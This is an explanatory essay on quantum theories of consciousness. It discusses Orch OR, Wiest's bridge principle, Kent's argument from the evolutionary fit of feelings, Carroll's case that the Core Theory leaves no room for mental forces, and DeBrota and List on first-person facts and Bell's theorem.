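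### A conjecture with proposed tests

Hartmut Neven, who leads Google's work on quantum computers, and colleagues including Christof Koch proposed in 2024 that a conscious experience arises whenever a quantum superposition forms, whereas in Orch OR it arises when the superposition collapses. They suggest that the structure of the superposition determines how the experience feels and that entanglement unifies it.

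One proposal for testing the conjecture that quantum processes create experience begins with biological experiments, such as checking whether xenon isotopes with different nuclear spins differ as anaesthetics in fruit flies and in small clusters of cultured brain tissue. A much more distant goal is to entangle a person's brain with a quantum computer. If the conjecture is right, the larger entangled state should give the person a richer experience, which the person could report.

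The isotope experiments could show that spin matters to anaesthesia, but radical pairs might explain that without any long-lived superposition. The brain–computer experiment has a deeper problem, because once the link is cut, the probability that the person will say any given thing depends only on the state of their brain. According to quantum mechanics, the brain could be in exactly that state without being entangled with anything, and the person would then be just as likely to report a richer experience. The reports therefore could not show that entanglement itself had made the difference.

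The conjecture also needs a criterion for what counts as a superposition. The state |0> can be written as a single alternative or as an equal superposition of (|0> + |1>)/√2 and (|0> − |1>)/√2. Unless some way of describing the electron is privileged, every electron is always in a superposition of something.

### Where one experience would end

Entanglement is extremely common, and a warm brain constantly becomes entangled with the air and light around it through decoherence. If every entangled system had one unified experience, a person's experience would include the room. Chalmers notes that on some interpretations of quantum mechanics, the only fully entangled whole is the universe, while on others, frequent collapses destroy the entanglement that the proposal requires.

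Entanglement and unified experience may not occur together. Brain regions that contribute to a single experience might share no long-lasting entanglement, since they communicate by ordinary nerve impulses. Physicists can also entangle particles kilometres apart without any sign that the pair has experiences.

Wiest replies that entanglement becomes an experience only through a collapse, and that only the brain's organised collapses produce a rich one. Amplitudes can cancel, and Wiest thinks that the brain "averages out" its disorganised entanglement with the surrounding air and light. This would separate one person from another, but decoherence normally spreads entanglement over more and more particles, and nobody has shown how microtubules would cancel it.

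Collapse also seems to destroy the unity that Wiest wants it to create. In Orch OR, each tubulin ends up in a definite state. Wiest correctly answers that every definite state is still a superposition under another description, but that does not make the state entangled. If one tubulin is in |0> and another in |1>, each has a state of its own, and redescribing each tubulin does not change that. Some entanglement between other properties might survive, but the theory would have to specify which properties and why their entanglement matters for experience.

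Wiest adds that a quantum theory could predict when one subject becomes two, as may happen when surgeons cut the main connection between the halves of a patient's brain. A theory based on ordinary nerve signals makes a similar prediction, because the cut stops most signals from crossing. The predictions would differ only if someone could stop the entanglement without affecting the signals.

### The missing bridge principle

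To explain experience rather than just accompany it, a quantum process would need a bridge principle, a rule that links a type of physical process to a type of experience. Wiest proposes that the unity of an experience corresponds to the unity of an entangled state at the moment of collapse, and that the pattern of entanglement corresponds to what the person experiences. He argues that without such a principle, a theory could only list which experiences accompany which brain states.

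The first half of the principle is fairly clear, but the second gives little detail about any particular experience, such as which pattern of entanglement goes with red and which with green. Wiest answers that microtubules register the brain's electrical activity through the flow of calcium. If so, the difference between red and green comes from ordinary neural activity, and entanglement contributes only the unity of experience. A rule that every gas has a temperature would leave a similar gap if it didn't specify how the temperature depends on the motion of the molecules.

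Ma and Wang reach a similar verdict in their April 2026 review. They call Wiest's principle an important step and consider microtubule theories the most developed in this respect. But they find that the principle relies on substantial metaphysical assumptions and leaves largely open the exact quality of an experience, its emotional feel, and how it can be *about* something. Fisher's proposal has to connect nuclear spins to neural activity and then neural activity to experience, and the second step is the hard problem again. Kerskens and López-Pérez offer no bridge principle for their brain scans. Ma and Wang conclude that no quantum approach yet satisfies all their requirements convincingly.

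Quantum theories have not closed the explanatory gap, so the hope that they would succeed where neuroscience had failed is no longer a reason to prefer them. This does not show that consciousness is classical, because classical theories have not closed the gap either.

### Why feelings fit survival

James's objection to feelings without effects came up in connection with zombies. Kent uses it to argue that new physics may be waiting to be found, roughly as follows:

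1. Feelings suit an animal's needs so well that natural selection must have shaped them, which it could do only if they have effects.
2. Present physics describes the brain's activity without mentioning feelings.
3. So present physics leaves out some of the causes of behaviour.

Someone who thinks feelings have no effects could say that a law of nature simply pairs tissue damage with pain, but it would then be luck that the law pairs damage with a feeling that fits it.

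Physicalists accept steps 1 and 2 but deny that step 3 follows. If pain is a brain process, a full physical description includes its effects without using the word "pain", just as a list of every molecule's movements includes the effects of a storm. Natural selection favoured animals in which damage set off this process, because it made them pull away and learn. In Carroll's everyday example, hearing that "she was conscious of being watched" lets us predict something about how she will behave.

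This answer is simple and needs no new law, but it works only if pain is a brain process, which Kent denies. James's argument therefore gives both sides a reason to reject the view that feelings have no effects. It does not settle whether to identify feelings with brain processes or look for new physics.

New physics would not automatically explain the fit either, and Kent admits he is still struggling even to sketch a theory that does. A law that allowed pain to influence neurons would also have to make pain push animals away from fire rather than towards it. Unless something about how pain feels guarantees this, the coincidence remains, in the new law instead of in biology. Kent still thinks the idea is worth testing, for example by checking whether the outputs of quantum computers depart from quantum theory.

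Wiest claims that Orch OR solves the problem without experience influencing matter. In his theory, unified quantum states give an organism physical advantages, such as a larger memory, and necessarily come with unified experiences. This might explain why evolution produced unified experiences, but it does not explain why burns hurt. If the same quantum states came with pain and pleasure swapped, they would have the same physical effects and survival value. Wiest says that in classical theories it is a "massive cosmic coincidence" that fire hurts, but it is still a coincidence in his own theory.

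### What known physics already covers

Carroll argues that there is very little room for the new influences on the brain that Kent has in mind. People consist of protons, neutrons and electrons, which interact through gravity, electromagnetism and the nuclear forces. Physicists call the theory of these particles and forces the Core Theory. It does not cover dark matter or the Big Bang, but *Physics in 100 Years* (2015) points out that experimenters have tested its equations under far more extreme conditions than chemistry or biology requires.

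Carroll points out that experiments have confirmed the theory for collisions that transfer up to about 10¹¹ electronvolts of energy between particles, while chemical reactions in living things involve less than 100. Physicists would have to be wrong about where the theory applies by a factor of a billion for it to fail in the brain. New particles or forces may exist, but any that could noticeably affect a neuron would already have shown up in experiments. *General Relativity, Mental Causation, and Energy Conservation* (2019) criticises Carroll for saying elsewhere that non-physical mental causes would overturn all of modern physics, but largely agrees that experiments would have found any fields or particles that carried psychic powers.

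In a 2021 blog post, *The Zombie Argument for Physicalism (Contra Panpsychism)*, Carroll presents this as a dilemma for non-physicalists, whose theories of consciousness must either leave the workings of the Core Theory intact or change them. His paper goes through the main possible changes.

| Proposed change | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Mental properties alter the probabilities in the Born rule | The theory must give the new rule exactly and say how the mental properties themselves change |
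| The mass or charge of a particle depends on the mental situation | Energy and momentum would apparently not be conserved |
| Electrons have additional mental states, such as "happy" and "sad" | The extra states would change how electrons scatter, which contradicts experiments |
| New laws apply only to very complex systems, such as brains | Particles would respond to distant parts of the system, whereas in the Core Theory fields affect one another only where they meet |

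Chemistry also rules out happy and sad electrons. An atomic orbital holds two electrons because an electron's spin has two possible values. If each electron could also be happy or sad, an orbital would hold four, and the periodic table would be very different.

Laws that apply only to complex systems are harder to exclude, because particle physicists usually study a few particles at a time. Carroll replies that a brain is not an extreme environment. It contains about 10²⁷ particles, but it is nearly empty by the standards of particle physics, with fewer than one particle for every 100,000 cubes whose sides are one electron Compton wavelength (about 2 × 10⁻¹² metres) long. This makes such laws implausible, though he acknowledges that it does not disprove them.

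Carroll's argument is weaker against Penrose. Collisions between a few particles provide little evidence about whether gravity collapses superpositions of heavy objects, and Carroll counts collapse theories among the possible physical accounts of measurement. But a collapse that follows purely physical rules doesn't help a dissenter who wants experience to be non-physical. Carroll says that if a separate mind triggered the collapse, collapse would be a modern version of Descartes's pineal gland.

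The other half of the dilemma is to leave physics unchanged and add mental properties that have no effects. Panpsychists, who hold that mind is present throughout nature, sometimes compare these properties to electric charge. Carroll objects that physicists believe in charge because of its effects, such as opposite charges moving in opposite directions in an electric field. As with Jackson's qualia, what people say about a mental property with no effects would also be poor evidence for it.

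To escape the dilemma, Simpson (2024) suggests in *Cosmopsychism and the Laws of Physics* that the universe as a whole has mental properties that explain why it follows laws at all. Mind would then have a role without changing any known law or breaking causal closure. But this does not yet explain why one brain process is painful and another is not.

### Objective description

DeBrota and List think consciousness and quantum mechanics have something in common, though neither explains the other. In their 2026 paper they argue that each gives us reason to doubt that science could in principle describe everything from no one's point of view. For consciousness, the doubt comes from first-personal facts, such as the fact that *I* am hungry, which call into question the three assumptions mentioned earlier: a single world, facts that all fit together, and facts that hold absolutely.

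Bell's theorem can be illustrated by a game for two players, Alice and Bob, who cannot communicate. A referee tosses a coin for each of them, and each answers "yes" or "no" after seeing only their own coin. If both coins show heads, they win by giving different answers. Otherwise, they win by giving the same answer. With any plan agreed in advance, they can win at most 75 per cent of the time on average. If they base their answers on measurements of entangled particles, they can win about 85 per cent of the time.

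To explain this, one must give up at least one of the following:

- **Locality.** What happens to Alice's particle does not depend on what Bob does far away.
- **Measurement independence.** The choice of measurements has no hidden connection with the particles.
- **Objective results.** Each measurement has a result that is an objective fact.

DeBrota and List break the last of these into smaller claims, which include the same three assumptions that first-personal facts threaten. One could, for example, give up absolute facts, as in relational quantum mechanics, where a result that is a fact relative to Alice need not yet be one relative to Bob. DeBrota and List think this works better for quantum mechanics than for consciousness. I could not tell from the list "relative to Anna, hungry; relative to Ben, not hungry" which of them I am. One could also replace the single world with many subjective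 ones. Science would then be like building a library with a book for each subject, rather than writing one book about the world, and the objective facts would be those that all the books share.

The quantum half of the argument applies only to those who accept locality and measurement independence. The de Broglie–Bohm theory rejects locality and describes a single world in fully objective terms. Penrose also treats collapse as an objective event that is the same for everyone, so the argument does not support Orch OR.

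DeBrota and List say they are not using quantum mechanics to explain consciousness, or consciousness to explain quantum mechanics. Relational quantum mechanics shows why the parallel between the two does not provide such an explanation. In this theory, facts can be relative to any physical system, including a detector in an empty laboratory, and nothing in the theory implies that the detector feels anything.
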